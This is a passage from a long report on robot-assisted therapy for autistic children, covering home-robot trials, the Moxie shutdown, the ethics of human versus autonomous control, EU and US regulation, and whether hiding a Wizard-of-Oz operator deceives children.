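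Meng and colleagues suggest that the robot may be a "comfort trap". Unlike people, it is predictable and always available, which calms a child but also gives the child less reason to practise with people. They present this only as a possible explanation, because they didn't measure how the children spent their time.

A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that parents gave their children more attention. Eleven of the 18 parents who put the robot away said they did more with their child instead, such as reading together or playing outdoors. This could improve a child's social skills whether or not the robot had been holding them back. Nine parents also reported more time with tablets or television, so human company wasn't the only thing that replaced the robot. The trial measured what happened when families replaced the robot with whatever they chose, and parents in another country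 might choose differently.

The parents also knew which group they were in. A parent who has just hidden a robot may look harder for signs that the child is turning to people, which could have affected three of the five measures. The eye test is less vulnerable to this bias because the children took it themselves and researchers scored it. Only the children without the robot improved, although both groups took the test equally often, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The eye test is therefore the best evidence in the study, although choosing a word for a pair of eyes is very different from comforting a sister.

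The children who lost the robot had a longer recorded history of autism than the others, about 21 months compared with 15, and may have had more therapy. Adjusting for this and for age didn't change the main results. The robot kept no record of its use, so Meng and colleagues relied on parents to report how often the children played with it and whether they played alone.

The anxiety results are hard to explain. The children who kept the robot received nothing new, yet their self-reported anxiety scores fell by more than a third in eight weeks. If the robot had been keeping anxiety down, the other children's scores should have risen once they no longer had it, but they barely changed. Researchers had to read the questions aloud to 28 of the 40 children at the start, and Meng and colleagues treat the children's answers as exploratory. The parents' ratings show a smaller benefit, which seems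 more believable, though parents who kept the robot might have expected it to calm their child.

The trial therefore weakens the case for leaving a general-purpose robot with an autistic child and hoping that social skills will follow. It doesn't show that an operator would solve the problem, because a child could become just as absorbed in a robot whose lines a therapist chose. Meng and colleagues suggest games that need a parent or sibling, tasks at the end of each activity that send the child to talk to someone, and a plan for using the robot less over time. Software could do all of this without an operator.

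Meng and colleagues cite 2025 research by Chen and colleagues on home robots meant to encourage family members to talk to one another. Scassellati and colleagues' robot already worked partly in this way, because a caregiver joined every session, and the children got better at joint attention with adults. A parent's presence may matter more than who chooses the robot's lines, but no trial has yet separated the two effects.

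### Moxie and the end of a service

Families can also buy robots that run without an operator. Moxie, a small blue robot with a screen for a face, went on sale in 2020. Its American maker, Embodied, offered it as a companion for children. Ackerman's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* described its aim at launch as promoting social, emotional and cognitive development. According to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*, Embodied made it specifically with autistic children in mind and charged $799.

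Children's experiences varied, even within a family. Inc. Russia describes two brothers in New York. The ten-year-old told Moxie about Minecraft and his toy collection and went to it when he wanted to talk. His older brother found it frustrating because it handled his way of speaking poorly and paused too long before answering. A therapist operating the robot might have understood the older boy, or at least noticed his annoyance, but could not have been available whenever the younger one wanted to talk.

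In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a sudden loss of funding. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie robot to stop working, probably within days. The robots relied on external servers that the company could no longer pay for, Sara Harrison reported in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026. Rowlands (2026) summarises and quotes her report in *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?*

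Harrison describes videos of distraught children and quotes a parent who called their autistic child "devastated". Another parent hoped the company would at least allow a couple of days for goodbyes. Some owners asked the robot what to do, including one quoted in Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* who wanted to know whether to keep it on a shelf once it was switched off. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) also write in *I don’t Want You to Die* that the abrupt end of a robot like Moxie can cause children significant distress.

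These accounts show that some children were very upset, but not how many, because parents are more likely to post a video of a crying child than of a calm one. In Meng and colleagues' trial, parents put the robot away on purpose, and the interviews revealed no lasting distress. One child asked for it a few times and adapted after about a week. Those parents had advance warning and advice on how to respond, and they could bring the robot back after eight weeks. Moxie's owners had a few days' notice of a permanent loss, so the difference in distress may be due as much to how the robot was removed as to how attached the children were.

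Not all the robots stopped for good, because Embodied's technical director created OpenMoxie, a program that runs the robot from a family's own equipment instead of the company's servers. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, a letter to owners, told them to install the newest update before the servers shut down, by 30 January at the latest. Saving a robot depended on a parent reading the letter in time and being able to follow technical instructions.

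Inc. Russia reports that Moxie returned to the market in 2025 under a new owner, and that the ten-year-old and his father were among those who tested the new version. The new company later announced that it was closing too and advised customers to delete their data and switch to OpenMoxie, so a child who had already said goodbye to the robot might have had to do so again.

The closures also raised questions about what would happen to the data Moxie had collected about children. Embodied said that it didn't store raw audio or video and processed much of the information on the robot, but Moxie still needed to keep a record of a child's interests and earlier conversations. Embodied promised in its *Closing FAQs* to delete all personal data if the company dissolved, but it also said that any buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it under the buyer's own privacy policy. Parents could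 not know in advance which would happen.

A robot can be autonomous without depending on a distant server. If it runs all its software locally, it can keep working after its maker closes, whereas a therapist controlling a robot over the internet could suddenly lose access to it. But autonomous consumer robots often rely on a server, because a small robot may not have enough computing power to hold a good conversation by itself. Children can lose access to operated robots too, for example when a therapist changes jobs or a charity's funding runs out, but a therapist usually knows the child and can plan the last session.

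### The missing comparison

To find out what an operator contributes, researchers would have to use the same robot, exercises and lines with similar groups of children, and vary only whether the operator or the robot chooses the responses. No trial of therapy with children appears to have done this. The developers of Kaspar used both autonomous and operated versions, but the games and equipment also differed between them.

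The closest study is Senft and colleagues' classroom experiment in Plymouth, which used the same robot and game throughout. Children learned about as much from the autonomous version as from the supervised one.

That result is promising for autonomy, but it doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent. With 25 children in each group, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.55 standard deviations on either side of the difference, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either version. The children were also playing a classroom game rather than having therapy.

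A proper trial in therapy would need to be large. If there is truly no difference between operated and autonomous robots, researchers would need about 70 children in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than half a standard deviation. That is twice as many as in the first DREAM trial. To show that it is smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 190 in each group. Researchers could use fewer children by adjusting for starting scores, or by giving each child some sessions with each kind of control. Giving each child both kinds works better for studying engagement and distress than learning, because a child who learns to wave in one session still knows how to wave in the next.

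The researchers would also have to keep an adult in the room in both groups. Otherwise, they would be testing the effect of removing the adult as well as the operator. The adult with the autonomous robot could comfort the child or switch the robot off, but not choose what it says. The researchers would need to count upset children separately, because a few bad sessions hardly change an average. Even if none of the 35 children in a group became seriously distressed, the true rate could still be as high as 8%.

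## What are the ethical reasons for keeping a person in control?

No trial has shown whether an operator makes robot therapy safer for a child, so the case for human control rests mainly on ethical arguments. Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams (2022) object that researchers pursue full autonomy for socially assistive robots in general without asking whether it suits the work. Their group at the Colorado School of Mines later interviewed nine operators.

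### Critical tasks

Applied to children's therapy, their argument goes like this:

1. Guidelines for choosing a robot's level of autonomy recommend more human control when a mistake could do serious harm, and when someone must be accountable for the result.
2. Therapy with children meets both conditions.
3. Therapy robots should therefore be closer to teleoperation than to full autonomy.
4. Researchers mostly build autonomous robots anyway, and they don't explain why.

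The second step is clearest in the group's later interview paper, where Elbeleidy and colleagues describe work with young children as especially likely to need safety and accountability. Maure and Bruno trace the guidelines to a 2014 framework by Beer and colleagues, which covers service robots in general, from household helpers to search-and-rescue machines.

To support the fourth step, the 2022 paper analysed five years of research on human-robot interaction and found that researchers were "overwhelmingly" developing or envisioning autonomous robots. Elbeleidy's doctoral dissertation, *Designing tools for care wizards* (2024), more cautiously refers to a "plurality" of research, meaning the largest group but not necessarily a majority. Maure and Bruno's later count fits "overwhelmingly", although their search favoured automated systems.

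Researchers may have a good reason even when they don't state it. Maure and Bruno cite Clabaugh and Matarić's view that Wizard of Oz control is unworkable for long studies in everyday settings, because someone would have to operate the robot throughout.

The argument's main weakness is that it treats therapy as a single task, although responding to a crying child is critical and praising a child for waving is not. The same guidelines, applied to each action separately, would let software give the praise but leave the response to crying to a person. Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams ask only for levels of autonomy "closer to teleoperation", which would allow this division.

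Reinmund and colleagues report that some researchers also criticize the idea of levels because it assumes that more autonomy for a robot must mean less control for a person. One of them, Shneiderman, proposes two separate scales, so that a design can score highly on both. For example, a robot might run a whole imitation game by itself within limits the therapist set beforehand, and the therapist could stop it at any point.

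Elbeleidy and colleagues discuss an earlier review by Scassellati and others, who argued that robots need autonomy because therapy is unpredictable and operators' controls are too crude for such complex situations. Elbeleidy and colleagues agree that therapy is unpredictable, but reply that engineers should improve the controls. Their reply is more convincing when the difficulty is understanding the child, because software is still poor at that. Better controls help less when the difficulty is speed, because the operator still needs time to choose a response.

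### When a child is upset

Elbeleidy and colleagues argue that a person should control the robot, mainly for safety. Children in therapy can become distressed without warning, and the wrong response can make the distress worse. A trained person can recognise distress and adapt to it, which software often can't do.

The programs that Rakhymbayeva and colleagues tested were little better than chance at judging whether an unfamiliar child was engaged, and a robot does more harm by missing a child's distress than by missing boredom.

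However, operators also make mistakes. An operator may be looking at the tablet when the child starts to cry, or may press "Try again" a moment too early. The argument also shows only that an attentive adult should be able to stop the robot, not that the adult should choose every line.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child becomes seriously upset in 10 of 100 sessions. The software misses five of these cases, and an operator, who is busy with the controls, misses one. If the robot is autonomous but an adult sits beside the child with a stop button and catches four of the software's five misses, one case goes unnoticed, as with the operator. The adult would do worse after coming to rely too much on the software, but most of the protection in this example still comes from the adult's attention to the child.

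A parent in the next room can't see a child covering their ears, and the robot may not detect it either, so the safety argument is strongest against leaving a child alone with an autonomous robot.

### Judgement and authority

Elbeleidy and colleagues also argue that controlling the robot is a form of power, and that trained professionals should hold it. Therapists bring empathy and judgement to each situation. The company and developers behind an autonomous robot make many of those judgements in advance, for children they have never met.

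A therapist's bad habit affects only the children on one caseload, while a fault in a software update could affect every child who has the robot. The company can correct the fault on every robot at once, but only if it finds out about it.

One reply is that some professional judgement follows rules, which software can apply. In the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, Wilson and Tickle-Degnen describe a manual that occupational therapists use to decide how much help to give. Its nine levels range from spoken support to doing the whole task for the person. The therapist gives only as much help as the person needs to make progress, because too much makes people dependent and too little leaves them lost.

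Wilson and Tickle-Degnen want a robot to choose for itself how much help to give older adults who are sorting medicines, a task in which a pill in the wrong compartment is easy to detect. Software could use the same nine levels of help with a child who is learning to wave, but it would still have to determine why the child hadn't waved, because a frightened child needs different help from one who hasn't understood.

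A robot that follows rules gives the same prompt whenever a child makes the same mistake, whereas an operator may be tired or impatient. euRobotics, a European robotics association, reports that autistic children feel comfortable with robots whose behaviour is simple and predictable. But an operated robot with stored lines is also fairly predictable, and an autonomous robot that responds wrongly to a child can repeat the error every time.

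The argument about professional power also depends on who operates the robot, because the choice is between a therapist's judgement and a company's only if the operator is a therapist. In published studies, the operator is often a researcher. When a researcher or volunteer is in control, a program that therapists helped to write may reflect more of their expertise than an untrained operator's decisions do.

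### Distance and human contact

A therapist who operates a robot sees what the child does after each line the robot speaks. Elbeleidy and colleagues argue that if software takes over, it distances the therapist from the child, making it harder for the therapist to monitor, review and improve the therapy.

This argument is strongest for a robot in a home that no therapist visits. In a clinic, an autonomous robot may have the opposite effect, because a therapist who doesn't have to search for buttons can watch the child more closely. Sensors can also record every turn, whereas DREAM's researchers complained that remote-controlled robots kept no such record.

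However, a software log contains only what the software detected. If the software mistook a child covering their ears for a failed imitation, a therapist who reads the log that evening will see a failed imitation. Video would solve this but intrude further on the child's privacy. In the same workshop proceedings, Shukla, Oliver and Puig ask whether collecting data about a person's emotions is necessary and proportionate, and who should decide when the person has limited intellectual abilities. They had adults in mind, but their questions also apply to a four-year-old. They suggest involving families, care providers and professional organisations as well as legal guardians.

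Therapy is meant to help children deal with other people. Elbeleidy and colleagues argue that a person who takes part can help a child use what they learned with the robot when they are with people. Without that person, the child may only get better at interacting with a robot. Meng and colleagues' home trial gives this some support, because the children who kept their robots did not become better at reading emotions from people's eyes.

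But controlling the robot doesn't guarantee human contact. A hidden operator controls everything the robot says, yet the child never meets the operator. A therapist bent over a tablet offers less company than one who lets the robot run on its own and plays alongside the child. The argument therefore supports having a person join in, who may have more time for this if nobody has to operate the robot.

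Most ethical writing about these robots concerns the care of older people, as Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras Genís (2021) note in *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics*. They reviewed 56 publications and sorted 26 ethical issues under well-being, care and justice. In a care home, the worry is that a robot will replace visits from staff or family. Reinmund and colleagues report that researchers are split on this. Some suggest that robots make residents feel less dependent on staff, while others see them as offering an illusion of friendship. In children's therapy, the robot is supposed to help the child interact with people again, so a clinic can check whether it does.

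### Families without a therapist

The best argument for autonomy is about access. A family may live far from a clinic, be unable to afford one or face a long wait. A robot that needs an operator is no use to them unless someone can operate it, but an autonomous one can be available every evening. On this argument, the family is better off with a robot that does some good and little harm than with nothing. Elbeleidy and colleagues accept both on-demand access and the difficulty of operating a robot as reasonable arguments for autonomy.

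Suppose a therapist has 25 hours a week for direct work, enough to operate a robot for 50 children for half an hour each. If the robots ran by themselves at home and the therapist spent ten minutes a week reviewing each child's progress, the same hours would cover 150 children. Even if each child benefited only half as much, the total benefit would be larger.

That calculation relies on the robot doing some good without the therapist, and no controlled trial of home robots has shown this convincingly. Elbeleidy and colleagues also note that autonomous robots tend to be expensive, so families who can't reach a therapist may not be able to afford a robot either. A therapist could instead operate a cheap robot over the internet, which would help families who live far away but wouldn't increase the number of therapists.

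Families who already have a therapist also face a risk, because a school or insurer that has paid for robots may see them as a reason to fund fewer hours of human therapy. Shukla and colleagues say that robots can't replace caregivers in residential care but can free their time for closer attention to each person. Whether the time is used that way depends on the people who set the budget. The access argument justifies giving an autonomous robot to a child who would otherwise have no therapy, but not using one to replace a therapist whom a child already sees.

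### Who answers for a harmful response

The last reason is accountability. If a robot harms a child, someone should have to explain what happened, put it right and prevent it from happening again. An operator who chose the response is easy to identify. With an autonomous robot, the choice may depend on a developer's rules, a company's training data, a clinic's settings and a third party's language model. In its description of the DREAM project, euRobotics likewise says that more autonomy for the robot means less control for the therapist, which makes it harder to say who is responsible.

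Suppose a robot tells a crying child to try again and turns up the music, and the child then refuses to enter the clinic for months. The table shows who would most naturally be accountable. Legal responsibility would depend on national law and any contracts between the clinic and its suppliers.

| Arrangement | Who chose the response | Who should answer first | What could shift the responsibility |
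|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, including Wizard of Oz | Operator | Operator and the clinic | The controls froze or sent the wrong line |
| Semi-autonomy | Operator or software, depending on the part | Whoever controlled the speech and music | The clinic can't tell which part failed |
| Supervised autonomy | Software, with the therapist's approval or silence | Therapist, clinic and developer together | The therapist had too little time to object |
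| Full autonomy in a clinic | Software | Developer or manufacturer, and the clinic that chose the robot | An adult in the room ignored the crying |
| Full autonomy at home | Software | Developer or manufacturer | A parent ignored clear instructions |

The hardest case is supervised autonomy, in which the software chooses a response and a therapist can object. The therapist may be recorded as approving a response even if they had only a second to object and were helping another child. The therapist then takes the blame for a decision the software made, and the company benefits because it can point to the therapist's approval when something goes wrong. This is more likely when therapists rely too much on the software.

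It is fair to blame supervisors only if they could see what the robot was about to do, had time to object, had a control that worked and were free to use it. If the therapist wasn't free because the clinic gave them two children to watch, the clinic is responsible for that. Reinmund and colleagues warn that when a robot and a therapist pass control back and forth, an unexpected change may leave the therapist unsure who is supposed to be in charge. Such a robot should at least record when control changed and whether the therapist acknowledged it.

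Accountability also doesn't require an operator. A company can explain a failure and pay compensation, and it probably has more money than a therapist. The EU's Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A family must show that the robot was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. However, a child who was only briefly upset would probably not qualify, and a company that has closed, as Moxie's maker did, may have no money to pay compensation.

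### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring a person in control. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some therapy robots. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the danger of over-relying on it, override its output and stop it safely. A clinic that uses such a system must have it overseen by people with enough training, authority and support.

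Article 14 doesn't require an operator. A therapist who approves each action the robot proposes would probably satisfy it, and an adult with a stop button might too, because the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. It is less clear what would count as effective oversight in a home. A parent who uses a robot privately doesn't have a clinic's duties, so the law can require the maker to provide a stop button but can't require the parent to stay in the room.

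None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for many systems, but the EU amended the Act in July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date the change took effect, six days before the original deadline. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, lists two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and education.
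- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws. The National Law Review includes medical devices among them.

A therapy robot can count as high-risk under Annex III for two main reasons. The first is that it recognises emotions, which the annex lists under biometrics. A robot that infers sadness from a child's face, voice or skin would therefore usually count, whether it works in a school, a clinic or a home. The second is that it assesses what pupils learn, including when the result is used to decide what they do next. A robot that scores a child's imitation at school and then picks a harder exercise might count, but it is unclear whether therapy goals are "learning outcomes" under the Act.

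Many therapy robots fall outside these rules. Playing a stored line at the press of a button is not artificial intelligence under the Act, and neither is following a fixed script written by a person. Robots on the market before the new dates will also be largely exempt from the high-risk duties unless their makers change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

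Since August 2026, a disclosure rule in the Act has required makers of AI systems that interact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The rule doesn't require a clinic to tell a child about a hidden operator.

### Reading emotions at school

Article 5 of the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July amendments, confirms that they didn't roll back anything already in force, so the ban still stands.

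The Act's ban on emotion-reading systems in educational institutions has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and its introductory text gives systems for therapeutic use as an example. A psychologist could therefore use an emotion-reading robot for therapy in a school if its maker sells it for that purpose, but a teacher couldn't use the same kind of software to see which pupils were enjoying a lesson. The ban wouldn't usually apply in a clinic, which isn't normally an educational institution.

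Robots that combine therapy with teaching are harder to classify. EmoRobCare's fruit game, for example, could be speech therapy for one child and a vocabulary lesson for another. Engagement is also hard to classify, because the Act's examples of emotions include happiness and sadness but not attention. However, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban treat inferring students' interest and attention as a prohibited use. A school that wants a robot to track engagement would therefore be safer relying on the medical exception than arguing that engagement isn't an emotion.

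A robot can avoid the problem by responding only to what a child visibly does. Detecting that a child has raised both arms is not emotion recognition, nor is detecting a smile, unless the software then infers that the child is happy.

### Medical devices and toys

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a robot is a medical device if its manufacturer says it is meant to treat, ease or monitor a disease or disability. A NAO could therefore leave the factory as a general-purpose robot and become part of a medical device when another company adds software for autism therapy. That company may then have to meet the manufacturer's duties. A companion robot marketed only as a way to help children practise social skills may fall outside the regulation, even if most of its buyers have autistic children.

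Manufacturers must show that a medical device's benefits outweigh its risks. The regulation doesn't require a person to choose a robot's responses, but a manufacturer who relies on a therapist to catch mistakes would have to show that this works. An AI medical device is also high-risk under the AI Act if an outside body must assess it. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs this assessment, but some simpler devices don't.

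The EU's toy rules cover products for play by children under 14, even if play isn't their only purpose. They would probably cover a home robot that tells stories and runs quizzes, but probably not one sold only to clinics, although its exercises look like games to the child. From August 2030, a new Toy Safety Regulation will require manufacturers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. An AI toy is high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs an outside assessment, and manufacturers can assess many toys themselves. The law may therefore not require human oversight of some of the robots most likely to be alone with a child.

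### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration regulates a robot as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, so the maker's claims matter there too. Federal privacy law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. That requirement covers many internet-connected robots but does not determine whether a human operator must choose their responses.

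Illinois has gone much further since August 2025, when its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act began barring licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or communicate with a client therapeutically. A psychologist in Chicago can still press a button to make a robot speak a prepared line, but probably couldn't let a language model speak to the child through the robot, even while watching and ready to stop it. The law covers mental and behavioural health, so it is less clear whether it applies to a speech therapist whose robot asks a child to name an object.

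## Is it deceptive to hide the operator from the child?

Hiding the operator is deceptive when it leads a child to think that only the robot is listening. The child may then tell the robot something they would not tell the adult who is listening. But therapists rarely need to hide, and a robot without an operator can also mislead a child, so this objection applies more to secrecy than to human control.

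In *Robots for Kids*, Kory Westlund describes operating a robot while hidden from the children it spoke to. In 2013 she sat in a kitchenette at a Boston preschool with a laptop, headphones and a microphone. In a classroom across the hall, 17 children waited for a turn to talk to Mox, a small fluffy robot. Mox spoke her words in a higher-pitched version of her voice and told the children it was very happy to meet them.

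Hiding the operator raises three separate questions: whether those children believed something false, whether the belief harmed them, and whether the truth would have spoiled the conversation. A child could be quite wrong about Mox and come to no harm, or could enjoy the conversation just as much after meeting the woman in the kitchenette.

### The original objections

The standard review of hidden operators is *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (human-robot interaction) (Riek, 2012). According to Maure and Bruno, it reports concerns about both the user, who is deceived, and the operator, who has to do the deceiving. Some researchers also argue that this is two people interacting through a robot rather than human-robot interaction, which would mean the child is talking to an adult without knowing it.

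In *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2015) describe two situations from their own studies, one in which children told secrets to robots and another that involved deception about whether the robot was acting by itself. They ask what these situations mean for children's privacy and for trust in a relationship, and add that many of the same questions will remain as robots become autonomous.

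### What the child believes

The child's belief about who is listening is what matters for privacy. A ten-year-old may know that NAO is a machine with motors and still assume that nobody in the next room can hear. A four-year-old may never have wondered where the words come from. Children also talk to puppets, often while knowing that somebody is moving them.

There is some evidence that children credit the robot with the operator's abilities. *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Tozadore and colleagues in which one group of children met an operated robot. Those children lowered their ratings of the robot's intelligence after the researchers revealed the operator.

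Adults can be just as unsure whether a robot understands them. Maure and Bruno describe a study by Chen, Ostrowski and colleagues in which families read stories with Jibo, a tabletop robot, while an operator sent it prepared lines. One parent said of Jibo, "you do not really know if it is really understanding you".

### Who hears a secret

Suppose a boy tells the robot that he is afraid of his older brother. If the operator is his therapist, professional rules limit whom she can tell, and she may be able to help him. If the operator is a researcher or a volunteer, someone he barely knows has now heard it. In both cases, hiding the operator took away the boy's choice about whether to tell that adult.

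Emily, the occupational therapist, thought children felt safer with a robot than with an adult, partly because an adult watches their every move. If the robot has a hidden operator, an adult is still watching, and the child may feel safe because they don't know that.

Harm can also come later, if the child discovers the operator and stops trusting the robot or, much more seriously, the therapist. A child who never says anything private and never finds out may not be harmed at all, but the deception would still need a justification, because the child had no chance to object to it.

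People outside therapy don't seem to excuse this kind of lie easily. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) summarises research in which people judged three imagined scenarios. They accepted a robot's lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. Hiding an operator is closer to a lie about capabilities, because it makes the robot seem to understand speech or choose its own replies. These opinions suggest that parents may object to a hidden operator even when the therapist means well, though they can't settle whether hiding one is ethical.

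### The operator's burden

Ethics committees check whether a study could harm its participants. *Wizard of Awwws* points out that they don't generally consider the researchers who run it, although secretly controlling a robot can affect them badly too. The paper is mainly about awkward or confrontational experiments, such as ones with unsettling robots, so most therapy sessions should be easier on the operator.

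In therapy, the operator may have to keep up the pretence with the same child for weeks. If the child asks, "Can anybody else hear me?", the operator has a second or two to lie, stall or give the secret away. A therapist who doesn't hide can prepare an honest answer for the robot, such as "Yes, Anna hears you too. She helps me talk."

### How often users know

The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* state that a person usually controls the robot "unbeknownst to the patient". Maure and Bruno's figures support this. Users knew the robot's level of autonomy beforehand in ten (45.5%) of the 22 studies with an operator. That percentage makes researchers look more open than they are, because in eight of the ten studies the users were operating the robot themselves and so almost certainly knew.

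In the remaining 14 studies, somebody else controlled the robot, and users knew this beforehand in only two. Both of those robots showed the operator's face on a screen. One let a caregiver visit older people at home, and the other let a police officer talk to a colleague playing a member of the public. These numbers imply that no researcher who operated a robot told its users beforehand, and that no child knew beforehand that another person was in control. Maure and Bruno considered only what users knew before the session, so some researchers may have told them afterwards.

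Researchers are a little more open about what the robot can do. Across all 70 studies, they explained the robot's abilities in 24.3% and let users discover them in 32.85%, for example in a warm-up session. They did neither in the other 42.85%.

Even an explicit explanation of a robot can leave out the operator. In a study by Tolksdorf and Rohlfing, an experimenter showed children the robot while it was switched off and said it could talk and use its motors to move. A researcher then controlled its pointing and turned its head towards the child. The explanation was true, but a child who heard it would have had no reason to suspect that a person was controlling the robot.

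### Does the truth spoil the session?

Researchers hide the operator to learn how people would treat an autonomous robot, because they fear that participants would behave differently if they knew someone was controlling it. Therapists don't have this reason, so hiding the operator makes sense in therapy only if it helps the child, for instance because the child would stop playing with the robot if they knew an adult controlled it.

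Nasir and colleagues tested the researchers' assumption with 29 adults. Each played three rounds of Connect 4 against a computer, with advice from a humanoid robot called QTrobot. An operator in a booth behind the player always controlled the robot. At the start, the robot truthfully told 11 people that a human was controlling it, falsely told nine that it was fully autonomous, and said nothing about control to the other nine.

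The groups did not differ significantly in how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy they found the robot. But when it asked them to prove that they were human, those who had heard that it was autonomous gave fuller answers than those who had heard about the operator. Differences in how often people took its advice in the second and third rounds were borderline. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on liking or trust.

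The more surprising result is what people believed at the end.

| What the robot said | Thought it was autonomous | Thought a person controlled it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human controls me | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| I am fully autonomous | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only three of the 11 people who heard the truth clearly believed it. This is mildly reassuring for a therapist who worries that honesty will ruin the robot's appeal, but it also means that one honest sentence may not end the deception. The robot itself told people that someone else was speaking through it, which is a poor way to convince them. A therapist would give the child much better proof by pressing a button in front of them.

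Tozadore and colleagues' result suggests that honesty about the operator can make a robot seem less clever to children. That may not matter in an imitation game, where a child can copy a wave without thinking the robot is clever. In *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal proposed a test that would be more useful to therapists. They would tell some children about the operator before the session and others afterwards, then compare the children's behaviour, learning and emotions.

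### Autistic children in therapy

Results from adults at a Swiss university, or from children in general, may not apply to an autistic child in therapy. In *The mentor-child paradigm for individuals with autism spectrum disorders*, Dubois-Sage, Jamet and colleagues (2023) review research on how autistic children understand robots. Some of it shows no difference between autistic and non-autistic children. For example, both groups class robots as toys at ages five to seven.

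Other findings suggest a hidden operator might be harder for autistic children to understand. Most children grasp at about three or four that another person may not know something, while autistic children and teenagers show a delay. To see why a hidden listener matters, a child has to keep track of who knows what, including that an adult outside the room now knows a secret. But Dubois-Sage and colleagues also cite studies in which autistic children taught the robot Kaspar the names of animals and corrected another robot's reading mistakes, so many can understand at least part of the idea that others may not know something.

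It is also hard to find out what a child has understood. Dubois-Sage and colleagues explain that young children often fail psychological tests because they misread the question. If an adult who obviously knows the answer asks, "Who makes the robot talk?", the child may wonder what the adult wants to hear. Three- and four-year-olds did better on a standard false-belief test when a supposedly ignorant NAO robot asked the question. A therapist could avoid some of this confusion by asking the child to make the robot say hello and seeing whether the child reaches for the tablet.

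Autistic children also differ greatly in how much they speak. Some speak fluently and may confide in a robot, so they have the most to lose from a hidden listener. Those who don't speak, like most of the children in the QAMQOR sessions, are unlikely to reveal a secret in words, but they may still behave differently when they think no adult is watching.

### Robots without an operator

If a robot is fully autonomous, the child is right to believe that it chooses its own responses, but can still be wrong about what it feels or understands. A program can make a robot say "I missed you" as easily as an operator can. EmoRobCare's developers told its language model to sound like a friend of the child's own age, and a child may not realise that the robot is not a child and has no feelings.

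Dubois-Sage and colleagues describe a teaching method that depends on this kind of pretence. A NAO robot plays a pupil, tells the child that it knows nothing and asks for help. The researchers suggest that autistic children might be more willing to help if adults presented the robot as having social difficulties. Many children will treat the pretence as a game, but a child who takes it literally holds a false belief about the robot, whether an operator or a program chose its words.

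Maure and Bruno argue that explaining too much can spoil a robot's effect. Their example is Paro, a robot seal with few abilities, which works partly because people imagine the rest. That is a fair reason not to list every sensor before a child strokes the seal, but it doesn't justify hiding who can hear the child, because imagination doesn't require a false belief about who is listening.

More people may hear what a child says to an autonomous robot than to an operated one. Autonomous robots often send speech to online services, and Maure and Bruno warn that this puts users' data in the hands of third parties. An operator hears the boy's secret once, but a recording of it could last for years and reach people he has never met, as Moxie's owners had reason to fear when the robot's maker closed. Operated robots can record children too, but they don't need to, since the operator can listen.

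Developers can reduce this risk by running the software on the robot or on a computer in the room. Shukla and colleagues described another planned safeguard in the workshop proceedings. Once their robot began adapting to its users, it would process emotional data only during the session. A robot that immediately deletes what it hears still listens, but a company has no stored data to sell or lose.

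### Showing, explaining and telling afterwards

The simplest remedy is for the operator to sit where the child can see them. The student thesis *The Illusion of an autonomous social robot in a therapy setting* (Spanier, 2019) states that therapists prefer a partly autonomous robot with a visible operator. Fine Art Miracles' therapist already works this way, sitting in the circle with the tablet. Some children may ignore the robot and watch the tablet or speak to the adult, but in therapy meant to help children deal with people, this could be a good sign. Seeing the operator isn't enough, though, if the child doesn't understand that the tablet controls the robot's voice.

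The therapist should therefore also explain to the child who controls the robot and who is listening, for example by saying, "I press these buttons to make NAO talk, and I can hear what you tell him." Letting the child press a button makes the explanation easier to believe, and the therapist can repeat it at later sessions. For an autonomous robot, the adult would instead say that a computer program picks the words, that the robot has no feelings and, if it is true, that a company may keep what the child says. Parents need the same information in more detail, since they decide whether the child uses the robot.

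Telling the child about the operator afterwards suits a single experiment in which knowing would change the result. It comes too late if the child has already told the robot a secret, and it makes little sense in a course of therapy. If the therapist reveals the operator after the first of eight sessions, the child may trust the therapist less, and the operator has been hidden for only one session. If the therapist waits until the eighth, the child learns that a trusted adult kept up a pretence for weeks.

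Some children won't understand any of these explanations. The therapist can still protect their privacy by leaving lines such as "You can tell me a secret" out of the robot's palette.

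## What do therapists, teachers, parents and children want?

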